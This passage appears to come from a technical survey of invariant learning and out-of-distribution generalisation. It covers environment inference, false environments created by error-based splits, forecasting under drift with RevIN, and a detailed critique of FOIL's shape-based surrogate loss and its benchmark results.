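For images, TIVA learns a function of the whole input that contains little information about the target. The argument above applies to individual variables and can fail for functions that combine them. In the two-feature example, X₁ and X₂ disagree in 32.5% of the examples of each class, so whether they agree is independent of Y. Yet where they agree, both match Y in 94% of examples, and where they disagree, X₁ matches Y in 35% and X₂ in 65%. Dividing the data by agreement therefore makes both features look unstable, whichever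 of them is the cause.

TIVA had mixed results against ZIN. It did better on land cover (68.3% against 66.1%) and had a lower worst-case squared error on house prices (0.43 against 0.48). On smiling faces, the better version of TIVA had a worst-case accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 67.3% for ZIN with seven annotations. In the hardest of six simulations, where the spurious relation varied least, TIVA scored about 35% and ZIN 65%.

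### Graphs and hidden environments

The same impossibility applies to classifying graphs, such as the graphs of atoms and bonds that represent molecules. In the basic example from *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023), each graph consists of an invariant piece and a spurious piece. The invariant piece mismatches the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece mismatches it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, both pieces mismatch the label 20% of the time. Swapping their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged, so any algorithm must fail in one of the two cases.

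Some methods for graphs try to create new environments, rather than infer existing ones, by combining the supposedly invariant piece of one graph with the remaining piece of another. Chen and colleagues show that this can make matters worse. If the method has confused the two pieces, the new graphs keep the spurious piece's link to the label and leave the truly invariant piece no better than chance at predicting it.

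They propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable. Every spurious piece must change its relation to the label between environments, and the invariant and spurious pieces must differ in how strongly they are related to the label. They write, incorrectly, that the second assumption also resolves the counterexample from Lin and colleagues. X₂ is the stronger predictor in both environments whether X₁ or X₂ is the cause, so the two processes each meet both assumptions, yet their pooled data are identical. To tell them apart, one would also have to know whether the stronger relation is the invariant one.

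Their method, GALA, gets this information from an assistant model. It divides the graphs by whether the assistant predicts them correctly, then looks for the piece that stays informative in both groups. The guarantee assumes that this division separates the variations of the spurious piece, much as EIIL assumes a biased reference model. On artificial graphs with three classes, where the invariant piece matched the label 80% of the time and the spurious piece 90%, GALA's accuracy was 76.4% and ERM's was 51.4%. Two methods that infer environment labels scored 38.5% and 51.8%. On six datasets about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, GALA beat ERM by about 1 to 4 points.

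In *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) treat the environment as a continuous hidden variable that affects what users of a recommendation system want. They also aim to use the preferences that depend on the environment instead of discarding them.

They first prove another impossibility result, that even unlimited records of choices don't determine which of a user's preferences are stable. The predicted choices stay the same if one transforms the hidden variable by any smooth invertible function and adjusts the rest of the model to match. The same is true if one mixes the stable and changeable parts of the user's preferences and undoes the mixing in the final layer.

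To remove this ambiguity, their method, CILER, models the distribution of the hidden environment with a fixed type of formula that depends on observed facts about the user. The environment affects preferences through polynomials whose coefficients also depend on these facts. If both forms are correct, the final layer loses no information, and the observed facts vary in enough independent ways, the choices determine the changeable preferences up to their order and scale. For prediction, CILER averages over the environments that are likely for the user, much like the formula that averages P(Y | X_I, U) over U.

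CILER ranked first on all twelve measures in tests on three datasets. On data from the delivery platform Meituan, split between training and test by weekday and weekend, its top 100 suggestions included 7.3% of users' choices, compared with 5.8% for the best competitor. On Yelp, where training and test data came from different regions, the relative gains were only about 3%.

CILER's theory assumes, however, that the distribution of the hidden environment given the observed facts is the same in training and in use. The distribution of choices given the inputs is then also fixed, so a flexible ERM model with enough data would learn the same predictions. CILER's structure may help when data are scarce, but its guarantee does not cover changes in P(U | X).

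### False environments

Several of these methods assign examples to environments by how well some model predicts them. This is risky when the errors are due to noise. Suppose

$$Y = X+\varepsilon,$$

where X and ε are independent and standard normal. There is only one environment, and the relation between X and Y is perfectly stable. Now split the examples by the sign of ε. The average of a standard normal variable, given that it is positive, is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the two groups have the averages

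$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=X+0.80\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=X-0.80.$$

The fit within each group looks excellent, with an error variance of 0.36 instead of 1. Training two competing predictors would produce nearly this division, since each reduces its error by specialising.

As in the earlier example where the mean of U differed between environments, no representation satisfies the IRM constraint here, and IRMv1 with a very large λ learns the right rule only if X has mean zero.

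EIIL's own criterion leads to a more harmful split. If the reference model predicts X, the derivative of an example's squared error with respect to the multiplier is −2Xε. EIIL therefore puts the examples where X and ε have the same sign in one group and the rest in another. Since the average of |X||ε| is 2/π ≈ 0.64, the least-squares slopes in the two groups are 1.64 and 0.36. IRMv1 then has to give X no weight, which doubles its error from 1 to 2.

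Something like this may have happened in Lin and colleagues' house-price experiment. EIIL's squared error on the training data was 0.68, compared with 0.11 for ERM, and its average test error was also about twice that of ERM.

An unobserved cause invites the same kind of split. Suppose that U is +0.80 in half of the examples and −0.80 in the rest, independently of X, and that

$$Y=X+U+\text{noise},$$

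where the noise is normal with variance 0.36. A model that predicts X again has errors with variance 1, and their sign matches the sign of U in 91% of the examples. The division is now largely real, but it is no better for invariant learning. It makes the relation between X and Y look unstable, although the effect of X is the same in both groups and U would do no harm if its distribution stayed fixed. FOIL, the forecasting method of Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, tries to limit the influence of U before it infers environments.

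Splitting by error helps when a shortcut causes the errors. In the coloured digits, a model that relies on colour is wrong when the colour is misleading, but shape is equally reliable in both cases, so the groups differ only in the shortcut. In the regression examples, the errors come from ε or U, so the groups contain no information about which inputs are stable.

A split that recovers U can still help prediction if each environment gets its own predictor. In the last example, knowing U would reduce the error from 1 to 0.36. But the sign of an error is known only after the target is observed, so something available earlier, such as a proxy, a location or the recent past, has to indicate which environment applies.

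This suggests checking inferred environments by trying to predict them from variables that were not used to make the split. Nothing predicts the sign of pure noise, so if a classifier does no better than chance, the environments are probably false or at least useless for prediction. Another safeguard is to assign whole groups of examples, such as all those from the same period, to the same environment, since independent errors largely cancel within a large group, leaving the effect of any shared cause.

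## What changes when data are ordered in time

Examples can naturally be grouped by time, since measurements from neighbouring days usually come from similar conditions. But unobserved causes are harder to avoid in forecasting, because some of the events that determine the outcome haven't happened yet when the model predicts it.

### Forecasting as an OOD problem

A forecasting model reads a fixed stretch of the past, the lookback window, and predicts a fixed stretch of the future, the horizon. With a window of L steps and a horizon of H steps, the input and target at time t are

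$$X_t=(x_{t-L+1},\dots,x_t),\qquad Y_t=(y_{t+1},\dots,y_{t+H}),$$

where x contains everything recorded at each step, usually including past values of y. A model of weekly flu cases might read twelve weeks and predict the next four. Moving t along the series gives the training examples.

The training examples come from the past and the test examples from the future, and conditions may have changed in between. Liu and colleagues therefore treat forecasting as an out-of-distribution problem. Shuffling the windows before splitting them would make the two sets similar, but the model would then train on the future it is supposed to predict. The number of windows also overstates how much variety the data contain, since three years of hourly records give about 26,000 windows but cover only three winters.

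### Two kinds of drift

Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, distinguish two ways a series can change. In a temporal shift, the distribution of the values changes, for instance in its level or spread, while the relation between inputs and target stays the same. In concept drift, that relation changes.

Suppose there are 100, 120, 140 and 160 flu cases in four successive weeks. Some years later, in a larger population, the counts are 1,100, 1,120, 1,140 and 1,160. Each count is 1,000 higher, but adding the latest weekly rise to the latest count predicts the fourth week correctly both times. This temporal shift can still cause errors in a model that extrapolates badly. A decision tree, for example, predicts averages of the targets in its training data, so a tree trained when counts never exceeded 200 can't predict 1,160.

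Now suppose a vaccination campaign begins, and counts of 100, 120 and 140 are followed by 120 in the fourth week instead of 160. The window has the same level and spread as before, but the right prediction is different. If half of the training examples come from each period and the campaign isn't among the inputs, ERM predicts 140, which is wrong by 20 in both periods.

*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) illustrates concept drift with an electricity customer for whom similar lookback windows were followed by different horizons. Noise could also produce a few such pairs, so they don't prove that the relation between window and horizon changed.

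### Causes outside the window

Besides causes missing from the dataset or the lookback window, events during the horizon can affect the target, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

| Missing information | Flu example | Does a longer window supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, but before the window | Size of last winter's epidemic | Yes |
| Never recorded | Arrival of a new strain | Only through its traces in other data |
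| Occurs during the horizon | A cold spell next week | No |

A longer window can help when a cause is unrecorded, if the window includes the cause's effects. For instance, a strain that arrived two months ago will have changed the growth in cases since then. But a longer window also gives the model more inputs, some of which may come from conditions that no longer apply.

Some information about the horizon, such as public holidays and weather forecasts, is available in advance, and a model can use it as an input. Zhao and colleagues try to predict the useful part of the rest. During training, their method searches the inputs from both the lookback window and the horizon for stretches that are consistently related to the target, and combines them into a surrogate feature. One model learns to predict this feature from the lookback window, and another combines the prediction with past values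 of the target to make the forecast. This may make the relation easier to learn, but the predicted feature can't contain information that the lookback window lacks.

Sudden interventions show this limit most clearly. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Long-Short Term State Under Unknown Interventions for Online Time Series Forecasting*, describe an exchange rate that depends on long-term financial revenue and on customs duties, which a new tariff policy can change abruptly. In their model, an intervention makes the short-term state independent of its own past. Their method did better than existing methods on several benchmarks. It aims to adapt quickly once new exchange rates arrive, but data from before the intervention contain no information about the new duties.

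### Environments from time

The simplest way to obtain environments is to cut the series into segments of fixed length, such as years, although a segment may contain two different regimes. Another way is to estimate when the distribution changed (the change points) and cut there. Grouping by season combines stretches that aren't adjacent, such as all the winters, which helps if conditions recur. If conditions drift continuously, any division is an approximation. ZIN can learn a division from the date.

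Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, extend invariant causal prediction to ordered data without environment labels. They call a subset S of the inputs invariant if

$$Y_t=\mu+\beta^\top X_t^S+\varepsilon_t\quad\text{for every } t,$$

with the same coefficients throughout and independent Gaussian noise of constant variance. The distribution of the inputs may change in any way. One version of their test works as follows:

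1. Fit a single regression of Y on the subset to the whole series, and rescale the residuals to a standard size.
2. Place a grid of possible change points on the series, and treat every stretch between two grid points as a candidate environment.
3. Regress the residuals on the inputs within each stretch, and find the largest difference in coefficients or variance between stretches that don't overlap.
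4. Repeat the calculation on simulated Gaussian noise with the same inputs, and reject the subset if the real difference is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

The rest works as in the original method, with the same 95% guarantee if the true causes satisfy the equation. The threshold accounts for the many comparisons because the simulations repeat the whole search over stretches. Estimating change points first and then applying the original method is riskier, because using the inputs to find them can invalidate the guarantee, while using only the target can miss changes in the inputs.

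An example from Pfister and colleagues shows why the third step includes the inputs. Let Y = X + noise for the first 100 observations and Y = −X + noise for the next 100, where X and the noise are standard normal. The pooled regression has a slope of about zero, and its residuals have variance 2 in both halves, so a plot of the residuals over time shows no change. Regressing the residuals on X gives a slope of 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. To detect gradual drift in the average residual, Pfister and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to the residuals over time and test whether it is flat.

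In simulations with 100 to 500 observations and two change points, the method found the causes almost as often as when it was given the change points. Pfister and colleagues also applied it to the monthly euro to Swiss franc exchange rate from 1999 to 2017. Most tests pointed to two of the nine candidate causes, the share of foreign currency investments in the Swiss National Bank's assets and Swiss GDP. The GDP result is doubtful because they converted GDP into euros using the month's average exchange rate, so this input partly contains the target.

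Like the original method, it should return no inputs if a missing cause, such as a new flu strain, makes every subset unstable.

### Neighbours and new regimes

Ordered data help environment inference mainly because neighbouring points usually share an environment. In the earlier example of false environments, splitting by the sign of the error shifted the averages by 0.80 in either direction. If the split must keep blocks of 25 neighbouring points together, and their errors are independent, the shift is only about 0.16.

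Overlapping windows reduce this advantage. With a horizon of 24 hours, two examples that start an hour apart share 23 of their 24 target values, so their errors are far from independent.

The recent past also indicates which environment applies now. If an environment lasts 50 days on average and is equally likely to end on any day, it has a 98% chance of lasting until tomorrow. Its chance of lasting another 30 days is only about 55%, so knowing the current environment helps less with long-range forecasts.

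Ordering data in time doesn't help with a regime that has never occurred. If ten years of flu records contain no pandemic, no way of dividing those years into environments will produce one that includes a pandemic.

### Reversible instance normalisation

A common remedy for drift in forecasting doesn't use environments at all. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced RevIN, which removes the level and spread of each window and restores them after the prediction:

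1. Compute the mean μ_X and the standard deviation σ_X of the lookback window.
2. Subtract μ_X from every value and divide by σ_X.
3. Multiply by a learned scale α and add a learned offset β, which are the same for all windows.
4. Apply the forecasting model f to the result.
5. Undo the third step, then the second.

For a window x, the forecast is therefore

$$\hat y=\sigma_X\,\frac{f(\tilde x)-\beta}{\alpha}+\mu_X,\qquad \tilde x=\alpha\,\frac{x-\mu_X}{\sigma_X}+\beta.$$

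With α = 1 and β = 0, RevIN converts the window 100, 120, 140, which has mean 120 and standard deviation 20, to −1, 0, 1. A model that has learned to continue the line outputs 2, which RevIN converts back to 2 × 20 + 120 = 160.

| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Forecast | Actual next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 120, 140 | 120 | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| 1,100, 1,120, 1,140 | 1,120 | 20 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
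| 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 100, 120, 140, then vaccination | 120 | 20 | 160 | 120 |

RevIN handles the changes in level and spread in the second and third rows. It fails in the last row because the relation between the window and the next value has changed. It also fails if a new strain doubles next week's count from 160 to 320. RevIN computes the mean and standard deviation from counts recorded before the strain arrives, so the forecast is still 160. Even after a change, the window's mean adjusts slowly because the window still includes older values. If the level jumps from 100 to 200 and only the last three of twelve values come after the jump, the mean is 125.

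RevIN requires that the change from the lookback window to the horizon, measured in standard deviations of the window, be predictable from the window's shape alone. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Dish-TS* that RevIN assumes the same mean and spread in both, but this overstates the problem, since the forecast of 160 is well above the window's mean of 120.

Berthelier and colleagues point out that this fails when a series has a ceiling. Suppose a hospital has 150 beds, and 100, 120 and then 140 are occupied. The next value can't exceed 150, which is 1.5 in standardised units. If 10, 12 and then 14 beds were occupied instead, the next value could be 16, which is 2 in standardised units. RevIN turns both windows into −1, 0, 1, so the model has to give the same standardised answer for both. *Dish-TS* predicts a separate level and spread for the horizon, which can help in such cases,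 but it also uses only the lookback window.

In experiments by Berthelier and colleagues, RevIN's learned scale and offset made almost no difference. RevIN greatly reduced errors on electricity data, but on traffic data, whose distribution changed little, it did worse than standardising all windows with the same mean and standard deviation.

In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) found the opposite for electricity. Adding RevIN to a linear model made its squared error nearly eight times as large at the shortest horizon, which they attribute to extreme outliers. However, they measure outliers by dividing the standard deviation by the median absolute deviation, and the latter is zero if more than half of the values in a window are identical. Long runs of missing readings recorded as zero would also produce extreme scores. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows and customers with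 many missing values, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Other kinds of changing data

IRM needs data from all environments at once, but a hospital may be unable to keep or share old records. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) studies environments that arrive one after another. In the river example, an ellipse of rules has zero IRMv1 penalty in a single environment, so a learner that retains nothing from the first environment can't single out the rainfall rule. The paper's method therefore maintains a probability distribution over models and penalises departures from it when a new environment arrives. It matched or beat earlier methods in most tests.

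In dynamic graphs, such as networks of co-authors, the connections and the conditions that shape them change over time. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) models how the environment evolves and generates possible future environments for training. *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a part of the graph with a stable relation to the target, and samples environments from a continuous distribution. Both papers report better predictions than existing methods. The second method assumes the sufficiency and invariance properties, so a missing cause can undermine it in the same way that it can undermine IRM.

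The timing of measurements can also act as a spurious feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization Under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, trained a network to recognise human activities from a random 20% of sensor readings. Its accuracy was 79.9% when the test readings followed the same pattern, but 54.1% when the same total number of readings was spread unevenly across sensors. Doctors often measure deteriorating patients more frequently, so the timing of measurements in medical records helps predict deaths, but this relation differs between regions. Existing OOD methods helped little when the link between timing and label was stable throughout training and reversed in the test.

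*COGS* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies time series by inferring the hidden variables that generate them and using only those that appear to cause the target. Its theory shows that data from enough sufficiently different environments determine each hidden variable up to its order in the list and an invertible change of scale. The method was competitive with existing ones on several real datasets. But the theory assumes an invertible function from the hidden variables to the measurements, so every hidden variable must be recoverable from the data. It doesn't cover a cause that has no effect on the measurements, such as a policy that takes effect after the measurement window ends.

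## Forecasting the part of the target that the inputs determine

No model can predict a cause that its inputs do not reflect, but such a cause can still distort what the model learns. If a new strain doubles flu cases one winter, ERM favours any rule that links the doubling to whatever else was unusual in that winter's data. Liu and colleagues, who stated the sufficiency and invariance properties used above, designed FOIL (Forecasting for Out-of-distribution generalisation via Invariant Learning) to prevent this. FOIL applies invariant learning to the part of the observed horizon Y that the inputs determine, rather than to the whole of Y.

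### Splitting the target

Liu and colleagues call this part Y_suf, for "sufficiently predictable". They were inspired by Wold's decomposition theorem, which splits a stationary series into a part that its own past determines and a part built from unpredictable shocks. To make their split usable, they add a stronger assumption:

$$Y=\alpha(U)\,Y_{\text{suf}}+\beta(U)\,\mathbf 1.$$

Y and Y_suf are lists of H future values, **1** is a list of H ones, and α(U) and β(U) are single numbers, unrelated to RevIN's learned scale and offset. U can scale all H values by the same factor and shift them by the same amount, but it can't otherwise change the shape of the series.

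Suppose the inputs determine Y_suf = (1, 2, 3), and U gives α = 2 and β = 5. The observed horizon is then (7, 9, 11). A model that forecasts (1, 2, 3) correctly predicts everything the inputs determine, but its mean squared error against the observed horizon is (36 + 49 + 64)/3 = 49.67.

Y_suf is unobserved, and the data don't determine it. For example, Y_suf = (7, 9, 11) with α = 1 and β = 0 gives the same horizon. FOIL therefore uses a loss that has the same value whether the forecast is compared with Y or with Y_suf, so it never has to compute Y_suf.

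### A loss that depends only on shape

The surrogate loss standardises the true horizon Y and the forecast Ŷ separately, each with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then takes the mean squared difference:

$$\tilde Y=\frac{Y-\mu(Y)}{\sigma(Y)},\qquad \tilde{\hat Y}=\frac{\hat Y-\mu(\hat Y)}{\sigma(\hat Y)},\qquad \ell_{\text{suf}}(\hat Y,Y)=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\big(\tilde Y_j-\tilde{\hat Y}_j\big)^2.$$

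Under the model above, the mean of Y is αμ(Y_suf) + β. If α is positive, its standard deviation is ασ(Y_suf). Both α and β therefore cancel:

$$\tilde Y=\frac{\alpha\,\big(Y_{\text{suf}}-\mu(Y_{\text{suf}})\big)}{\alpha\,\sigma(Y_{\text{suf}})}=\tilde Y_{\text{suf}}.$$

In the example, the horizon has mean 9 and standard deviation 1.63, and the forecast has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.82. Both standardise to (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the surrogate loss is zero.

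Expanding the square shows what the loss measures. The average square of a standardised list is 1, and the average product of two such lists is their correlation r, so

$$\ell_{\text{suf}}=1+1-2r=2-2r.$$

Berthold and Höppner (2016), in *On Clustering Time Series Using Euclidean Distance and Pearson Correlation*, derived the same identity for comparing whole series. (Liu and colleagues write the covariance of Ŷ and Y where the correlation should be, which is correct only if both are already standardised.) The loss ranges from 0 to 4. For the true horizon (7, 9, 11), some forecasts compare as follows:

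| Forecast | Squared error | Correlation | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 7, 10, 10 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 49.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 11, 9, 7 | 10.67 | −1 | 4 |
| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 | 4.6 million | 1 | 0 |

Losses of this kind existed before FOIL, but for a different purpose. *TILDE-Q* (2022) introduced one to get the shape of forecasts right. It stays the same when a series is shifted up or down, multiplied by a constant or moved in time. A later loss, in *Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), combines the correlation within short segments with terms for their variance and mean, so errors in level and spread still affect the loss.

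FOIL's standardisation also differs from RevIN's, which uses the mean and spread of the lookback window rather than the horizon. In the flu example, the lookback counts were 100, 120 and 140. If a new strain doubles the next three from 160, 180 and 200 to 320, 360 and 400, a model with RevIN that continues the earlier trend has a mean squared error of 32,667. Its surrogate loss is zero, because the mean and spread of the true horizon already contain the effect of the strain. But the surrogate loss removes the error only in training. In use, the forecast is still half the true number of cases, and FOIL can't correct it because the mean and spread of the horizon are unknown until the horizon is over.

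Standardising the target also weights windows more equally in training, an effect unrelated to unobserved causes. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, prove that converting forecasts back to their original units before computing a squared error multiplies each window's gradient by the square of its scale. A window with ten times the spread counts a hundred times as much for the same relative error. When they computed the loss on standardised targets instead, forecasts improved in all 24 of their comparisons with large pretrained models. They standardise with the lookback window, so their loss still penalises a wrong level and doesn't remove the effect of U. Part of any gain from FOIL could therefore come from the more equal weighting.

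### Inferring environments from shape

FOIL works with any forecasting network. The network serves as the representation Φ, and a final layer w turns its output into a forecast. Each inferred environment e also has its own final layer, or head, w_e. Training starts from random environment labels and repeats four steps:

1. With the labels fixed, update Φ and w using the joint loss described below.
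2. With Φ fixed, fit each head to the windows in its environment.
3. Move each window to the environment whose head predicts it best.
4. Replace each window's label with the most common label among its neighbours in time.

If D_e is the set of windows in environment e, the second step solves

$$\min_{\{w_e\}}\ \sum_e \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(X,Y)\in D_e}\ell_{\text{suf}}\big(w_e(\Phi(X)),\,Y\big).$$

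The third and fourth steps assign the window at time t to

$$e(t)\leftarrow\arg\min_e\ \ell_{\text{suf}}\big(w_e(\Phi(X_t)),\,Y_t\big),\qquad\text{then}\qquad e(t)\leftarrow\operatorname{mode}\{e(t-r),\dots,e(t+r)\},$$

where the radius r sets how many neighbours vote. After training, FOIL discards the heads and forecasts with Φ and w alone. The published code, AdityaLab's *FOIL (ICML2024)* (2024), comes with an example that runs one script to infer the environments and then another to learn the representation, whereas the paper alternates between the two.

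Assigning windows by their surrogate loss avoids one kind of false environment. In the earlier regression examples, splitting by error separated high targets from low ones, whether the difference came from noise or from U. Here, two heads whose forecasts differ only in level or scale have identical losses, so they can't produce that split, and only differences in the shape of their forecasts can separate the windows.

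The vote among neighbours guards against splits that follow noise in individual windows. With weekly data and r = 2, five windows vote on each label, so the vote removes a single stray label, but it also removes a real change that affects only two successive windows.

Another problem remains. Liu and colleagues describe the goal of environment inference as minimising

$$H\big(Y_{\text{suf}}\mid\Phi(X),E\big)-H\big(Y_{\text{suf}}\mid\Phi(X)\big),$$

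where E is the inferred environment. In other words, the label should add as much information as possible about Y_suf to what the representation already contains. The intention is to expose spurious features that are still in Φ. But a label that simply records the outcome does this best of all. Suppose half of the horizons rise in a straight line and half fall. One head can then always predict a rise and the other always a fall, both with zero loss, and the "environments" are just the two outcomes. Voting doesn't prevent this, because epidemics rise and fall for weeks at a time. Huang and colleagues added a term to EDNIL that keeps environments independent of the target for this reason, but FOIL has no such term.

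### The joint loss

The first step of the loop trains the forecasting model itself:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \operatorname{avg}_e R^e_{\text{suf}}(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda_1 R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda_2\operatorname{Var}_e\big(R^e_{\text{suf}}(w\circ\Phi)\big).$$

Here R^e_suf is the average surrogate loss in environment e, and R is the ordinary squared error on the raw horizons, averaged over all windows. The first term trains the model to predict the shape of the horizon and gives each environment the same weight, however few windows it contains. The last term is the V-REx penalty applied to the surrogate loss, and λ₂ sets its strength.

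The middle term is needed because the surrogate loss does not constrain the level or scale of the forecast. Without it, a forecast of (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) would score as well as the correct (7, 9, 11). Liu and colleagues describe the choice of λ₁ as a trade-off, since a larger value adds more information about the mean and spread of Y_suf but also more of the influence of U.

Standardising removes one weakness of V-REx. In the river example, V-REx selected the gauge over the rainfall rule because the rule's errors were larger where the river's level varied more. After standardising, environments that differ only in the scale of the target have the same surrogate loss. But unequal noise is still a problem for V-REx if the shape of the horizon is harder to predict in some environments than in others.

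Suppose flu follows a clear curve in winter, where the best possible correlation is 0.9, and mostly fluctuates at random in summer, where it is 0.1. The surrogate losses are then 0.2 and 1.8. The summer forecasts can't improve, so the only way to reduce the variance is to make the winter forecasts worse. Ignoring the λ₁ term, the joint loss is lowest when the winter correlation is

$$0.1+\frac{1}{2\lambda_2},$$

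provided that λ₂ is above 0.625. With λ₂ = 1 the winter correlation falls to 0.6, and with λ₂ = 5 to 0.2. The ordinary loss on raw Y works against this, which is a second reason to include it.

### How the ordinary loss brings U back

For given inputs, the ordinary squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the average horizon,

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X]=\mathbb E[\alpha(U)\mid X]\,Y_{\text{suf}}+\mathbb E[\beta(U)\mid X]\,\mathbf 1.$$

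Both averages on the right depend on how often each value of U occurred in training. Suppose that, for the same inputs, U left the target values over the horizon at (1, 2, 3) half of the time and changed them to (7, 9, 11) the other half. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is their average, (4, 5.5, 7). If U then permanently takes the values that produce (7, 9, 11), that forecast has a mean squared error of 12.42.

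The forecast (4, 5.5, 7) also has a surrogate loss of zero against both horizons, since all three are rising straight lines. More generally, if FOIL's model of the target is exactly right and α is always positive, the ERM forecast 𝔼[Y | X] is Y_suf multiplied by a positive number and shifted. Its surrogate loss is zero in every environment, so the variance penalty is also zero. The ERM forecast therefore minimises all three terms of the joint loss, for any positive λ₁ and any λ₂. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, FOIL and ERM would make the same forecasts for inputs like those in training.

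Any advantage of FOIL must then come from limited data, a limited network, the details of training or noise that the model of the target leaves out. Limited data is a plausible source. If U changes once a year, three years of records contain only three values of it, and ERM can easily attribute their effects to the wrong inputs. The surrogate loss isn't affected by those three values, so it gives a cleaner signal about shape. FOIL has no more information than ERM about the level. Its implementation also includes RevIN, which takes much of the level from the lookback window.

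### When U changes the shape

Liu and colleagues allow α to be any function of U, but the derivation works only if α is positive. With α = −2 and β = 13, the horizon for Y_suf = (1, 2, 3) is (11, 9, 7). A model that forecasts Y_suf perfectly then has a surrogate loss of 4, the worst possible value. If α is zero, the horizon is flat, so its standard deviation is zero and the loss is undefined.

U also has to stay constant over the horizon. Suppose a model forecasts 160, 180 and 200 cases, and a lockdown in the third week cuts the last count to 100. The correlation is −0.72 and the surrogate loss is 3.44, so the model gets a heavy penalty for an event it could not have foreseen. This situation is common because outbreaks and policy changes, two of Liu and colleagues' examples of U, begin on particular dates. A longer horizon is more likely to contain such a date.

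Liu and colleagues suggest dividing the horizon into segments, so that U only has to be constant within each one. Very short segments don't work, however. Two different values always standardise to −1 and +1, so for segments of two steps the loss is 0 if the forecast has the direction right and 4 if it doesn't, with no slope in between for gradient descent to follow. Longer segments avoid this, but standardising each one separately discards the differences between them, such as whether next month will be worse than this one.

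FOIL can't be used with a one-step horizon, because a single value has no spread to divide by. It therefore can't be applied to the examples with Y = X + U, where the target is a single number. It needs several target values that share the same U, much as an economist can cancel out a household's unrecorded traits by comparing its data from different years.

Nearly flat horizons cause a milder problem. The counts 100, 101, 100 and the counts 100, 200, 100 standardise to the same values, so the surrogate loss gives random variation in a quiet month as much weight as an epidemic. Ordinary squared error avoids this problem, although it gives large movements too much weight relative to small ones.

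### Invariance is a separate assumption

According to Liu and colleagues, the sufficiency and invariance properties both hold when Y_suf is the target. Sufficiency holds by definition, because Y_suf is the part of the original target that the inputs determine. Invariance doesn't follow from that definition, because the inputs may determine Y_suf by one rule before a vaccination campaign and by another after it.

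The inputs can also contain unstable proxies for U. Liu and colleagues give the number of hospital records as an example of a spurious feature in flu forecasting, because flu's share of the records varies by season. Suppose a model correctly predicts 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 records for the next three weeks and takes 10% of each number to forecast 100, 120 and 140 flu cases. These forecasts are right in winter, but in summer flu's share is 2%, so the true counts are 20, 24 and 28.

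| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 9,387 |
| Surrogate loss | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate losses are equal, so the variance penalty is zero, even though the model relies on the kind of feature that invariant learning is supposed to remove. FOIL's penalty depends only on the shape of the forecast. A spurious feature that makes the level or scale wrong affects only the ordinary loss, which pools all the environments as ERM does.

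The theory behind the joint loss doesn't fill this gap. Liu and colleagues want a representation that maximises

$$I\big(Y_{\text{suf}};\Phi(X)\big)-I\big(Y_{\text{suf}};E\mid\Phi(X)\big),$$

which rewards information about Y_suf and penalises any that the environment adds. For the claim that this finds the invariant features, they cite *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, whose theorem on optimal OOD prediction assumes both sufficiency and invariance from the start. The joint loss also replaces the second term with the variance of the losses, and equal losses don't imply equal relations. In the dam example, the rule 1.5X had an error of 1.25 in both valleys, although the slopes were 2 and 1.

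The penalty also can't remove a spurious feature whose relation to the target is the same in all the inferred environments, so FOIL depends on its heads finding environments where that relation differs.

Zhao and colleagues, all three of whom worked on FOIL, later used the surrogate feature described earlier to try to add the missing information instead of removing its effects. To build this feature, their method learns a weight for each stretch of the inputs, drops the stretches with below-average weights and treats the rest as invariant. But it learns the weights from the pooled training data, so a spurious pattern that was common in training can also get a high weight.

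## What the forecasting experiments show

With unlimited data, FOIL and ERM should make the same forecasts, so the case for FOIL depends on how it performs with the limited data forecasters have. Liu and colleagues tested it on four common benchmarks: daily exchange rates, the weekly share of patients with influenza-like illness, and hourly electricity transformer temperatures from two Chinese counties, with each county a separate benchmark. They combined FOIL with three neural networks (Informer, Crossformer and PatchTST) and averaged results over three training runs. The influenza models used 36 weeks of data to predict the next 4 to 24 weeks. The others used 96 time steps to predict the next 24 to 720.

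FOIL lowered the squared error in all 72 combinations of dataset, network and horizon. The table gives the average reduction over the six horizons.

| Dataset | Informer | Crossformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 81% | 62% | 31% |
| Influenza | 76% | 80% | 27% |
| Temperature, first county | 85% | 73% | 10% |
| Temperature, second county | 78% | 60% | 11% |

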